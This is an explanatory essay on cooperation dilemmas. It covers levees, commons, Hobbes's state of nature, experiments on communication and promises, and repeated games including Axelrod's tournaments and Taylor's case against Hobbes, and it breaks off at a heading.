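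A group is more likely to provide a public good voluntarily if its members value it unequally. Econlib's *against the state and its public goods* restates de Jasay's case as the claim that some people want certain public goods enough to pay for them even though others will free ride. If a warehouse owner on the flood plain stood to lose $30,000, it would make sense for them to buy the whole $25,000 levee whatever the neighbours did. This requires someone with an unusually large stake, and Lee's example has no such person because its residents are identical.

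Sugden also disputes de Jasay's view that public goods come in lumps with a critical minimum. De Jasay argues that too small a supply leads to crowding, which excludes people. Sugden replies that a city can add parkland a little at a time, and each addition makes the parks less crowded and more pleasant. A levee fits each view in part, since a gap can make it useless, but a few more inches of height will protect the town from a few more floods. To the extent that protection rises gradually, the residents again face the version where $250 buys $5 of benefit.

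People may not know where the minimum lies, either. *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* (McBride, 2004) shows that for a large class of cases, more uncertainty about the threshold raises equilibrium contributions if the good is valuable enough and lowers them if it is not. McBride's experiment supported these predictions only moderately, and his subjects did not behave as if they were maximising their expected payoffs.

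One possible remedy is to deliberately raise the minimum number of contributors. The economist Bolle finds that in groups that struggle to agree on who should pay, if everyone gains from a project, requiring all of them to contribute is better for everybody than any lower threshold, despite the unnecessary cost. Nobody can then hope for a free ride. On the flood plain, however, this would turn the 60-payment levee into the version where one refusal ruins the plan.

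### The crowded pasture and the empty one

The commons differs from the standard dilemma in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy models Hardin's pasture by giving each herder one cow and a choice between grazing it and keeping it off. It calls this a "mild" dilemma, in which grazing is never worse for the herder and is sometimes better. Restraint mostly benefits the herders who graze their cows, since a herder who keeps a cow at home has little use for good grass.

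Suppose ten herders own one cow each, and a grazing cow earns 10 units minus one for each cow on the pasture. If all ten cows graze, or none do, the herders earn nothing. They earn the most, 25 units between them, when five cows graze. The temptation to graze a cow also grows as other herders hold back, because a tenth cow earns nothing while a lone cow earns 9.

A fine that kept every cow off the pasture would therefore be as wasteful as overgrazing. A regulator would have to find the right number of cows and decide whose cows could graze. Ostrom's herder game avoids both problems by assuming that the herders know the limit and can each graze half that number.

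### Which game did Hobbes describe?

The main question in the dispute over Hobbes's state of nature is whether people would attack even if they were sure others were peaceful. They would in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma but not in an assurance game. In the repeated dilemma that Kavka and Jean Hampton prefer, they might hold back to benefit from peace later.

*Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* gives payoffs of 4 for mutual peace, 3 for attacking a peaceful person, 0 for mutual attack and -2 for being the only peaceful one. With these numbers, keeping the peace is better than attacking only if the other person is more than two-thirds likely to keep it too. Hampton thinks people in the state of nature fight because they are too short-sighted to see the long-term gains from cooperation. The paper argues in response that far-sighted people would fight too if they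 had no assurance that others would keep the peace.

Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, argues that no single game is enough, because Hobbes describes two kinds of people. "Moderates" want only to be safe, while "dominators" also enjoy conquest. Two dominators face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and two moderates face an assurance game. When a moderate meets a dominator, the dominator attacks whatever the moderate does, so the moderate does better by attacking too. Moderates often cannot tell whom they are facing, and a mistake could kill them, so Eggers expects them to strike first even against each other. On the payoffs above, a moderate should attack if more than a third of strangers are dominators, even if every other moderate would keep the peace.

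If Eggers is right about these encounters, a sovereign who reliably deterred the dominators would also remove much of the moderates' reason to attack. The sovereign would need both to punish some people and to reassure the rest, so Hobbes's conclusion depends less on which of the two games applies than the scholarly dispute suggests.

Eggers also finds situations in which neither would work. Sometimes two people each need the same food to survive and cannot share it. One person's gain is then the other's loss, so a sovereign has no cooperative outcome to enforce. Government can still help indirectly by making people feel secure enough to plant crops and raise cattle, which makes such shortages rarer.

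Gabriella Slomp and Manfredi La Manna have proposed Chicken instead, which implies that a person facing an attack would rather submit than fight. Eggers rejects this because the victim might die before getting a chance to surrender.

### Evidence about real payoffs

These disputes would be easier to settle if researchers had measured the payoffs in real cases, but *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, by the philosophers Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), finds that they rarely have. In biology, many writers have used the game to explain cooperation between animals. The paper quotes Clements and Stephens, who wrote in 1995 that there was no evidence of unrelated animals cooperating where the payoffs were known to fit the dilemma. A 2002 paper by Johnson and colleagues accepted one example in nature, from a study of a virus. Real dilemmas may still be common, since unmeasured payoffs could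 fit the dilemma, but anyone who bases a policy on it has to establish the payoffs for that case.

Northcott and Alexandrova look most closely at the informal truces between enemy troops in the trenches of the First World War, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod explained in 1984 as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They think he argues too briefly and informally that the soldiers' payoffs were those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The historian whose research Axelrod used estimated that truces held only about a quarter of the time, overwhelmingly between non-elite units, whose attitudes and incentives differed from those of elite troops. Soldiers who kept a truce also came to feel morally bound by it. Axelrod recognised that the easiest way to model this would be to change the payoffs, which could mean that the soldiers were by then playing a different game.

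## Would it be enough for the players to talk?

A common objection to the prisoners' story is that Tanya and Cinque confess only because the police keep them in separate cells, and that they would agree to stay silent if they could talk. The objection matters for the argument for government, which includes the claim that only coercion can get people in a Prisoner's Dilemma to cooperate.

Ostrom took the objection further. Investigators separate prisoners on purpose, but people who share a forest or a fishery can talk to one another and change the rules they live under. Whether a group manages to do so is a question of fact, and the answer varies from place to place. She complained that many analysts treat the users as trapped, yet assume that scholars and officials outside the group can see the problem, design better rules and impose them. She quoted Sugden, who compared the government in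 such theories to "the US Cavalry in a good Western", always ready to come to the rescue.

Talking and changing the rules are separate abilities, and talking is the easier of the two to study in a laboratory.

### Why a promise should change nothing

Game theorists call communication "cheap talk" when it has no direct effect on the payoffs and binds no one. Suppose the two herders meet before the season, and each promises to graze only half the animals the meadow can feed. Their promises don't change the payoffs, so defection is still the dominant strategy.

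The promise doesn't convey any information either. Each herder is 11 units better off when the other cooperates, whatever he plans to do himself. A herder who intends to overgraze therefore has as much reason to promise restraint as an honest one. Similarly, if Tanya and Cinque cared only about their own sentences, both would confess even after swearing loyalty to each other.

A binding agreement is different because someone will reliably enforce it. Suppose each herder leaves 2 units with a neighbour, who will give the money to charity if that herder overgrazes. The payoffs are then the same as in Ostrom's game with a fine of 2, and cooperation is dominant. The herders had to talk to arrange the deposits, but they keep the agreement because of the deposits. They also need a neighbour who will watch the meadow and not steal the money.

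### Agreements that need no enforcement

Talk should help more in an assurance game such as the stag hunt. If two hunters agree to hunt stag and each believes the other, both will do it.

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that even an agreement of this kind may be worthless when each player wants the other to cooperate regardless of what he himself intends to do. This is true of the assurance game proposed for Hobbes's state of nature. Someone who has already decided to attack earns 3 if the other person is peaceful and 0 if the other person fights, so he too wants others to believe his promise of peace. Since peaceful people and attackers both make the promise, it should not reassure anyone.

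The stag hunters don't have this problem. A hunter who goes after hares earns 3 whatever the other does, so he gains nothing by tricking the other into waiting for a stag. Even in Hobbes's case, two people who believe each other's promises have no reason to break them. But Aumann argues that the payoffs alone give them no reason to believe those promises.

### Eight people and a shared resource

Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are only words. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this claim in the laboratory with groups of eight. Each player divided tokens between a private investment with a fixed return and a shared resource whose return per token fell as the group put more in.

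The group earned most when it put a total of 36 tokens into the shared resource, but self-interested players would reach an equilibrium at 64, or 8 each. The extra profit from using the resource is proportional to X(72 − X), where X is the total number of tokens. This gives 36 × 36 = 1,296 at the best total and 64 × 8 = 512 at the equilibrium, so self-interested players would get about 40 per cent of the possible gain. A player's best choice depends on how many tokens the others put in, so the game is not strictly a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it poses the same basic problem because choices that make sense for each player leave everyone worse off.

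Groups that could not talk did even worse than the equilibrium, because they put in more than 64 tokens. After ten rounds, some groups could discuss the problem face to face before deciding privately at their terminals. Nobody enforced their agreements. Players learned only the group's total after each round, so a cheat could stay anonymous. They often agreed on a joint plan and kept to it. When the total was too high, they used the next meeting to scold the unknown offender. Repeated discussion raised their earnings substantially, although in theory it should have made no difference.

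In another version, the players could not talk but could pay a fee to fine someone. A selfish player in a game with a known end would never pay it. But the players imposed many fines, mostly on people who had taken too much, though a few who had been fined seem to have retaliated by fining players who had taken less. The group used the resource better, but the fees and fines cost so much that its net earnings fell.

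Some groups could both talk and decide whether to have fines. Those that adopted their own system earned 90 per cent of the maximum after paying for the few fines they imposed. But these groups chose their system, so they may have been more cooperative than the others to begin with.

The number of tokens each player has also matters. *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (2014) reports that groups that talked before every round earned nearly 100 per cent of the best return when each member had few tokens, but only about 60 per cent when each had many. This may be because a player with more tokens can do more harm by cheating. Suppose seven players keep to their fair share, an average of 4.5 tokens each. If the eighth invests 10 tokens in the resource, he nearly doubles his own profit from it and cuts the others' by 15 per cent. If he invests 20, he earns about two and a half times what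 he would by cooperating and cuts the others' profit by 43 per cent.

It is unclear how much the fines added. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* describes a similar experiment in which letting players punish one another did not increase cooperation or the yield from the resource, whether or not they could also make informal agreements. The agreements worked significantly better, even without punishment. The groups that earned 90 per cent had chosen their own fines, which may explain some of the difference.

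Most participants in these studies were university students, but talking had broadly the same effect when the economist Juan-Camilo Cardenas ran a version in rural schoolhouses in Colombia. He asked more than 200 villagers who used local forests to decide how many trees to harvest.

### How much talk helps on average

Two large reviews confirm that these results are not unusual. In 1995 David Sally reviewed 35 years of experiments and found that communication significantly increased cooperation. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Balliet combined 45 estimates and found an average effect of 1.01 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages.

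A newer analysis, *Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2025), combined 191 estimates from 76 studies and found a smaller average effect of 0.46. Greater use of computer chat in recent experiments could explain part of the drop. Jin and colleagues would expect a new experiment's result to fall anywhere from -0.69 to 1.62, so in some settings talk may do nothing or even reduce cooperation.

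Punishment had a somewhat larger average effect on cooperation, 0.60, but this figure leaves out the cost of the punishment, which cancelled the gains when Ostrom's players could fine one another but not talk.

Jin and colleagues found that talk helps most where the players' interests conflict most, the opposite of what theory suggests. They measure conflict in a two-player game by K = (R − P)/(T − S), which is close to 1 when there is little conflict. K is 10/12, or 0.83, in the herder game. The corresponding figure for the four-player game with the doubled pot is 20/40, or 0.5. By their estimate, the effect of talk would be about a third of a standard deviation larger in the pot game.

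Talk's larger effect in severe dilemmas may arise partly because people cooperate more in mild ones anyway, which leaves less room for improvement. When cooperation rates were compared across studies, counting only people who had played against real partners, the pattern was too weak to distinguish from chance. This is too little evidence to conclude that talk works best in severe dilemmas, but there is also little sign that it works only in mild ones.

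What people can say also matters. When experimenters let group members communicate only by posting amounts they might contribute, which they could revise as others posted theirs, total contributions hardly changed. Chat rooms and face-to-face meetings raised cooperation more than punishment did on its own.

### Do promises make people honest?

In a group discussion, people argue, plan, joke and make promises at once. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) isolated the promises in a simpler game, which students played once with an anonymous partner. The first player chooses whether to trust the second. If not, each gets $5. If so, the second player can take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives the first a five-in-six chance of $12. Rolling costs the second player $4 and is worth $10 on average to the first.

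A selfish second player would never roll, so the first player should never trust the second. In some sessions, the second player could send the first a handwritten message before either chose. In another version, each player got $7 if the first did not trust the second, which made trusting less attractive.

| | $5 each without trust: no messages | $5 each without trust: messages | $7 each without trust: no messages | $7 each without trust: messages |
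|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player trusts | 56% | 74% | 23% | 47% |
| Second player rolls | 44% | 67% | 25% | 49% |
| Both | 20% | 50% | 8% | 31% |

Across both versions, 79 per cent of the second players who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who could have promised but did not. This gap of 46 percentage points overstates the effect of a promise, because people who already meant to roll were probably more willing to promise it. A fairer comparison includes everyone who could send a message, whether or not they promised. On that basis, the share who rolled rose by 23 points, from 34 to 57 per cent.

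In theory the promises should have carried no information, but in practice they were a good guide to whom to trust. In the $5 version without messages, first players who trusted earned $4.40 on average, less than the $5 they could have had for certain. Those who trusted after receiving a promise earned $7.50. In the $7 version, first players earned about $8.30 when they trusted someone who had made a promise, but only $1.60 when they trusted someone who hadn't.

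Messages from the first player to the second did not help. Only 39 per cent of second players rolled when the first player could send one, about the same as without messages. It mattered that the person who could cheat had spoken, since a friendly word or a request from the person at risk was not enough.

### Why people keep their word

Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by guilt, which they suggest people feel when they give others less than those others expected. Let τ be the second player's estimate of how likely the first thinks he is to roll. He then believes that the first expects 10τ dollars. If γ measures how sensitive he is to guilt, taking the $14 is worth 14 − 10γτ to him, so he will roll when this is less than 10, that is, when γτ is greater than 0.4. If he thinks the first player gives him a 50 per cent chance of rolling, he will roll only if γ is above 0.8. If a promise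 raises that chance to 80 per cent, he will roll if γ is above 0.5.

The experimenters asked the second players to guess how much trust the first players had in them. In the $5 version with messages, those who rolled guessed 73 per cent on average and those who didn't guessed 45 per cent. This fits the theory, but the players guessed after making their choices, so those who had decided to roll may have assumed that others expected it of them.

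Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, designed an experiment to separate the wish to meet expectations from the wish to keep a promise. He concluded that expectations could not explain the effect of promises and that people value keeping their word for its own sake. But Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, found that when players could send only a ready-made promise or nothing, they behaved much as they did without any messages. If giving one's word were all that mattered, the ready-made promise should have worked too. Perhaps choosing a standard line does not feel like giving one's word, or does not convince the recipient. Later experimenters changed the expectations directly and found that people who had made promises responded to them, so both motives probably matter.

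The participants do not seem to have kept their promises just to impress the experimenters. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the 2006 experiment with a double-blind procedure that hid each person's choices from the researchers as well, and found results statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

Other explanations concern the group. Talking may make strangers feel that they belong together, or remind them of a social norm of keeping agreements. Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, argues that norms explain cooperation in games that people play only once. Pavitt (2018), in *The path to cooperative action during group social dilemmas*, treats group identity, norms and trust as working together with what people say. Discussion also lets a group agree on a plan, as Ostrom's players did when they worked out how many tokens each should use. But a plan does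 not give selfish people a reason to follow it, so planning alone cannot explain why they would cooperate in a single play.

Guilt works rather like a fine that people impose on themselves. Suppose a herder who breaks his promise loses 2 units to guilt, but only when the other herder has kept his. Overgrazing alone is then worth 9 units instead of 11, and the other payoffs stay the same.

| | Second herder keeps promise | Second herder breaks promise |
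|---|---|---|
| **First herder keeps promise** | 10, 10 | -1, 9 |
| **First herder breaks promise** | 9, -1 | 0, 0 |

The dilemma has become an assurance game. A herder does better to keep his promise if he thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to keep his. Talk can therefore help both by making cheating unpleasant and by giving each herder more confidence in the other.

A strict game theorist could reply that people who feel such guilt are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but this reply doesn't help the case for government. The herders would still face the money payoffs that seemed to justify a fine, and they would cooperate without one.

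### Talking to a partner again and again

The latest experiments mostly involve repeated play, where cooperation can be an equilibrium even for selfish people. Cooperation is then easier to achieve by talking, because the players may only need to agree on which equilibrium to aim for.

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, with an 80 per cent chance after each round that the game would continue. Most played against a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Without communication, they cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds. A single chat before each game raised this to 84 per cent, and chatting before every round raised it to only 85 per cent.

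Repeated chats seem to help human players cooperate more than a single chat does. Anwar and Georgalos based their design on an experiment by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler, in which a chat before the game raised cooperation between human partners by 53 percentage points when players could observe each other's moves fairly accurately. Further chats raised cooperation again, because players could return to agreements they had left incomplete. Anwar and Georgalos's chatbot usually opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, so people who played against it had little to renegotiate.

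In these games, participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when a partner defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time.

Talk can also help people choose whom to cooperate with. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) models players who announce their intentions before a Prisoner's Dilemma. Some cooperate only with partners who have also announced that they will cooperate. Mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1, and defecting against a cooperator gives 1 + r, where r is greater than zero, so a player can still gain by announcing cooperation and then defecting. The paper attributes the usefulness of the announcements to the players' network of connections. Its result is theoretical and concerns which strategies spread, so it does not show how often real people would keep their word.

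### High stakes and large groups

Keeping a promise in the 2006 experiment cost $4, and the participants earned $16 on average. People might not behave the same way with $4,000 at stake, and the competing explanations lead to different predictions. If all the payoffs were a thousand times larger, the harm to the disappointed partner in the guilt model would grow as fast as the temptation, so the condition for rolling would still be γτ > 0.4 and the stakes would make no difference. If people instead feel a fixed discomfort about lying, a discomfort that outweighs $4 may not outweigh $4,000. On that view, promises would fail when the stakes are high, which is when people most want a government to enforce them.

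Talking is less practical in large groups. If every resident of the flood plain spoke for two minutes, a meeting of 100 would last more than three hours, and one of 10,000 would go on for two weeks without a break. Hume made a similar point about a thousand people trying to drain a meadow. Balliet found that communication had a larger effect in larger groups, but the groups in such experiments are tiny compared with a town. In the handbook chapter *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, Ostrom called the effect of group size one of two major theoretical puzzles remaining.

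The levee fails unless all 100 residents pay $250. If they all promise to pay, and each promise is 99 per cent reliable, each resident faces only a 37 per cent chance that the other 99 will all pay. That is too low to make paying worthwhile for someone who cares only about money.

Discussion is more useful for the levee that needs only 60 payments, because it can settle who will pay. If the residents draw lots to choose exactly 60 people, the agreement needs no enforcement as long as each of the 60 expects the others to pay. But paying is worthwhile for each of them only if each of the others is at least about 98.8 per cent likely to pay. The residents must also accept the draw, and someone who expects the levee to be built anyway has a reason to refuse.

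Talk works among strangers, since the participants in most of these experiments did not know who their partners were. But they shared a room or a university, and the rules guaranteed that everyone could communicate. Ostrom and her colleagues found that the pessimistic predictions held up well where people did not know one another and could not communicate effectively, and so could not develop agreements, norms or penalties.

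### How much is left for an outside authority?

If the herders would otherwise both defect, an agency that stopped all overgrazing would raise their combined profit from 0 to 20. But if they can talk, the agency's benefit should be measured against what they would earn after talking. Suppose each herder cooperates 57 per cent of the time, the rate among the second players who could send messages in the 2006 experiment. Each defection costs the pair 10 units, so their combined profit would average 11.4, and the agency could add at most 8.6. If both herders made promises and kept them 79 per cent of the time, the average would be 15.8 and the agency could add at most 4.2. An agency that cost 10 units a season would therefore be worth paying for if the herders could not talk, but would cost more than it added if they could.

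These rates come from a different game with small stakes, so they are only a rough guide. They do show why it can be misleading to judge a regulation against a world where nobody talks.

Talk is a good substitute for an official who mainly announces a plan or reassures people that others will cooperate, but a poorer one for an official who finds out who has cheated. Ostrom's players saw only the group's total, so they could scold an offender only in general terms. Whether people keep their agreements also matters to outsiders, since rival sellers can use the same kind of conversation to raise prices.

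People who refuse to promise are a harder problem. In the 2006 experiment, 43 of the 91 second players who could send a message did not promise to roll, and two-thirds of those 43 chose to keep the $14, which broke no promise. An agreement among the neighbours who attended the meeting would not bind a flood-plain resident who stayed away, but a tax would.

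## What changes when the same people deal with each other again?

In the example so far, the herders share the meadow for only one season, but real neighbours may share one for decades. If one herder overgrazes this year, the others may retaliate next year. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same players play the game round after round, and each can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds.

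### A hundred rounds at RAND

The game that Flood and Dresher's two colleagues played a hundred times in 1950 already had this form. The payoffs, in pennies, were:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 0.5, 1 | -1, 2 |
| **First player defects** | 1, -1 | 0, 0.5 |

If both had always defected, the first player would have earned nothing and the second 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, they would have earned 50 cents and $1. They earned 40 and 65 cents, according to Roth (1993) in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*. The first player cooperated in 68 rounds and the second in 78. Their earnings imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14.

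Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* describes the notes the two players kept as they played. They began to cooperate after about ten rounds, but the first player resented earning less and kept defecting now and then. The second usually retaliated in the next round, and once wrote "The stinker". Both cooperated from round 83 to 98, the first player defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

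Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against Nash equilibrium, and thought a principle of splitting the difference explained the results better. Nash replied that the players were in "one large multimove game", not 100 separate tests of his theory, and that a strategy in such a game includes reactions to the other player's earlier moves. He described one such strategy: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. If both players used it, they would be very nearly at an equilibrium in a game of 100 rounds, and exactly at one in a game with no fixed end. He suggested rotating the players and hiding their choices until the end, so that they could not react to each other's moves. Flood and Dresher printed his comment but kept their own interpretation.

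### How much the future has to matter

Game theorists now call Nash's strategy "grim". Whether it can sustain cooperation depends on δ, which is how much the next round counts relative to this one. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the herders will share the meadow again next season, and each values next season's profit at 95 per cent of this season's. Then δ is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

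Suppose the second herder follows the grim strategy. If the first always cooperates, he earns R every season, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, or R/(1 − δ). If he defects now, he earns T once and can then earn no more than P in each later season, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

**δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

In the herder game, the threshold is (11 − 10)/(11 − 0), or 1/11, so a one-in-eleven chance of sharing the meadow again is enough to deter a herder who values next season's profit as much as this season's. If a lone defector earned 15 instead of 11, the threshold would rise to 5/15, or 1/3. In the RAND game, it was 1/2 for the first player and 2/3 for the second, who had more to gain from cheating.

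The threat is also believable, because once each herder expects the other to defect forever, neither can do better than to defect too. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe a Nash equilibrium as a self-enforcing agreement, because each player wants to keep to it if the others do. A promise of restraint between two herders is not self-enforcing if they deal with each other for only one season, but it can be if they expect to meet again.

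### When everyone knows the last round

The calculation assumes that there is always some chance of another season. If the herders instead know they will share the meadow for exactly ten seasons, both defect in the tenth because nobody can retaliate later. In the ninth, both foresee this and know that restraint will bring no reward, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth season and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it gives the same result for any payoffs that make each round a Prisoner's Dilemma.

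The argument seems to apply to everyone, since nobody lives forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a shopkeeper and a customer who know they will never make more than a trillion sales. They would cheat at the trillionth sale if they reached it, so it seems they should cheat at the first. But this requires each of them to follow a very long chain of reasoning, to be certain that the other will follow it too, and to believe, even after years of honest dealing, that the other is about to cheat.

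A small doubt about whether the other player will always defect can be enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose a herder in the ten-season game thinks the other herder plays "tit for tat" with probability p and otherwise always defects. Tit for tat means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. If the first herder defects throughout, he earns 11 against tit for tat and nothing against a constant defector. If he plans to cooperate for nine seasons and defect in the tenth, but switches to defection for good if the other defects in the first, he earns 101 against tit for tat and −1 against a constant defector. The second plan is better when 101p − (1 − p) > 11p, or when p is above 1/91.

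According to the encyclopedia's entry, people behave much the same in long games of fixed length as in games with an uncertain end, except in the last few rounds. The RAND players fit this description. A drawback of these explanations, the entry notes, is that they attribute people's ability to cooperate to gaps in their knowledge or reasoning.

### What the folk theorem proves

Cooperation is only one of the outcomes that patient players can sustain. The folk theorem, as Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) state it in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, is that if players are patient enough, any payoffs that are feasible and "individually rational" can arise in an equilibrium whose threats are believable. Feasible payoffs are averages that the players could reach by some sequence of moves. They are individually rational if each player gets at least as much as he could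 secure whatever the other did, which in a Prisoner's Dilemma is P.

Two herders could therefore both show restraint every season and earn 10 each, or do so only every other season and average 5. They could also settle into a very unfair pattern in which the first herder overgrazes every other season, the second always holds back, and both overgraze for ever if either breaks the pattern. The first then averages 10.5 and the second 4.5. The second accepts this because he would otherwise get nothing, and the pattern is an equilibrium whenever δ is at least 0.36.

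Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. A herder facing someone certain to defect every season loses a unit each time he cooperates. The theorem proves that cooperation is possible without an enforcer, but it does not predict that people will cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called the large number of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches".

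The table gives the total value of the herder game when δ is 1/2 and each herder either plays grim or always defects.

| | Second herder plays grim | Second herder always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First herder plays grim** | 20, 20 | -1, 11 |
| **First herder always defects** | 11, -1 | 0, 0 |

This is an assurance game. A herder should play grim if he thinks the other is more than 10 per cent likely to do so. Taylor (1987), in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, finds the same structure and expects the players to cooperate, because both prefer that equilibrium and neither would expect the other to choose the worse one. His prediction relies on an extra assumption about how people reason, which experiments have since tested.

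### Taylor's case against Hobbes

Taylor thinks that the one-off game "had little to do with anything of importance in the real world". Countries decide every year how many whales to catch, and people decide again and again whether to refrain from violence and fraud. He grants the Hobbesian that each of these choices, taken alone, is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but shows that self-interested people can still cooperate if they value the future enough. This refutes the claim that their cooperation logically requires coercion by a state. Conditional cooperation involves a threat, but the players can carry it out themselves by ceasing to cooperate.

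He extends the result to groups of any size. Suppose everyone contributes as long as all the others did so in the previous round. One refusal then ends all contributions, so each person weighs the gain from one free ride against the loss of the good from then on. In the four-player game with the doubled pot, where T = 50, R = 40 and P = 20, the threshold is (50 − 40)/(50 − 20), or 1/3.

The same reasoning applies to the levee if residents have to pay for it every year. Suppose each $250 again buys every resident $5 of protection. When all 100 pay, each gains $250 a year after costs. A lone free rider gets $495 of protection for one year and nothing afterwards, so δ must be at least 245/495, or about 0.49. Group size has little effect on this threshold. If full payment still gave each resident $500 of protection, the threshold would be 0.44 in a group of ten and just under 0.5 in a town of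 10,000.

But the arrangement is fragile, because it works only if a single refusal makes everybody stop paying. If every resident would overlook one refusal, each has a reason to free ride, because doing so has no consequences.

Taylor shows that part of a group can also cooperate even if the rest never do. If 60 residents pay only as long as the other 59 do, each of those 60 gains $50 a year, while each of the 40 free riders gains $300. This is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.83. The residents then face a version of Chicken, since each would rather be one of the 40.

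Taylor is cautious about how far this supports life without a state. The book revises one from 1976, and he says he offers its closing discussion of anarchy less confidently than before.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Robert Axelrod made the repeated dilemma famous in the early 1980s by asking game theorists to submit computer programs to play it. Each program played all the others, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit for tat, one of the simplest, won the first tournament, which had 14 entries. It also won the second, whose 62 entrants had seen the results of the first.

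Axelrod thought Tit for Tat succeeded because it was never the first to defect, retaliated at once, forgave an opponent who went back to cooperating, and was easy to understand. In the first tournament, the top eight places went to the eight programs that were never the first to defect. This result encouraged the view that cooperation could spread among self-interested players with nobody in charge.

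Tit for tat requires slightly more patience than grim in some games, because a player who cheats can return to cooperating and then cheat again. Taylor proves that two players who use it are at an equilibrium only if δ is at least as large as both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). Both are 1/11 in the herder game, but if T is 15, the second is 5/11, compared with 1/3 for grim. Mistakes are a bigger problem for tit for tat. If both players occasionally make the wrong move, one slip starts a long series of retaliations, and in the herder game their average profit over a long period falls from 10 to 5. More forgiving strategies do better when mistakes are rare.

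Tit for tat's victories also depended on which strategies it faced. In the closest imitation of Axelrod's tournaments, held for the twentieth anniversary of his 1984 book, it finished fourteenth out of 50. Researchers have since trained programs against a library of about 230 strategies, and one of these programs would have beaten tit for tat in either original tournament. Its behaviour is hard to follow, which casts doubt on Axelrod's advice to be clear.

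Taylor objects that success in Axelrod's tournaments is poor evidence about whether people in a town will help pay for a public good. Axelrod's players meet in pairs, and each pair plays a whole repeated game together, while a person in a town responds to how many others are paying.

### When punishment hits the innocent

Two herders can punish each other precisely, since only the offender suffers from the other's overgrazing. The residents cannot do this by refusing to pay for the levee. If one stops paying, the other 99 each lose only $5 by ignoring it, but if they stop paying too, each loses the $250 a year that the levee was worth after costs. They would be tempted to overlook the first refusal, and anyone who expected that would have no reason to pay.

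Shorter punishments reduce the damage. Suppose that in the four-player game everyone keeps their money for two rounds after a defection and then starts giving again. The defector gains 10 once and loses 20 in each of the two rounds, so the threat deters defection if δ + δ² is at least 1/2. That means δ must be at least about 0.37, slightly more than the 1/3 needed when the punishment lasts forever. The three innocent players also lose 20 each per round, but only for two rounds.

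Taylor accepts that conditional cooperation is harder in large groups, and considers this the effect of group size most worth taking seriously. One remedy he discusses is to divide a large organisation into local branches small enough for members to react to one another and to shame those who do not contribute. Wolitzky (2022) emphasises in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that cooperation in large populations depends on who deals with whom, what they know, and which rewards and punishments are feasible. Much therefore depends on whether the group can punish only the offender.

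### Leaving a bad partner

Refusing to deal with someone is one such punishment, and people in markets use it often. A customer who gets bad meat can try another butcher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "optional" Prisoner's Dilemma, in which either player can opt out and leave both with a payoff better than mutual defection but worse than mutual cooperation. Defection is then no longer dominant, even in a single round, because opting out is the better response to a defector.

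Suppose each herder could rent a private field and earn 4 units a season there. A herder whose partner overgrazed would move to the field instead of staying to earn nothing. He would lose less by punishing his partner this way, but the punishment would also be milder, because the partner could rent a field too. The threat of leaving would deter cheating only if δ were at least (T − R)/(T − 4), which is 1/7 instead of 1/11. If T were 15, the threshold would be 5/11 instead of 1/3.

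The threat doesn't deter an offender who can immediately find another trusting partner. He can overgraze one meadow after another and earn 11 every season, while honest herders earn 10. People can guard against this by being wary of newcomers, for example by putting every new pair through a trial season in which neither earns anything. A cheat then gives up 10 units next season to gain 1 now, which deters anyone whose δ is at least 0.1, or 0.5 if T is 15. Honest newcomers have to go through the trial too, unless they can show how they treated their last partner.

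This reply helps defenders of markets most where people can choose whom they deal with. But the flood-plain residents would have to move house to get away from a neighbour who won't pay, and nobody can take their share of clean air elsewhere.

### Short horizons

Some people have little reason to care about the next round. If T is 15, a herder who is 80 per cent likely to sell up after this season will overgraze, because his δ is at most 0.2. Long gaps between dealings have the same effect. Someone who values next year at 90 per cent of this year values a deal ten years away at only 35 per cent. The encyclopedia's entry mentions this as an explanation of why people are more courteous in a village than in a big city and tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones.

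Dealing with each other repeatedly does not guarantee cooperation, even among a few well-informed parties. The whaling countries in Taylor's own example dealt with one another every year and still overhunted. He adds that even a single user, acting rationally, can run down a resource if they care much more about present profits than later ones. When impatience causes the overuse, the problem is not really a failure to cooperate, and putting one owner in charge would not solve it.

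### What people do in the laboratory

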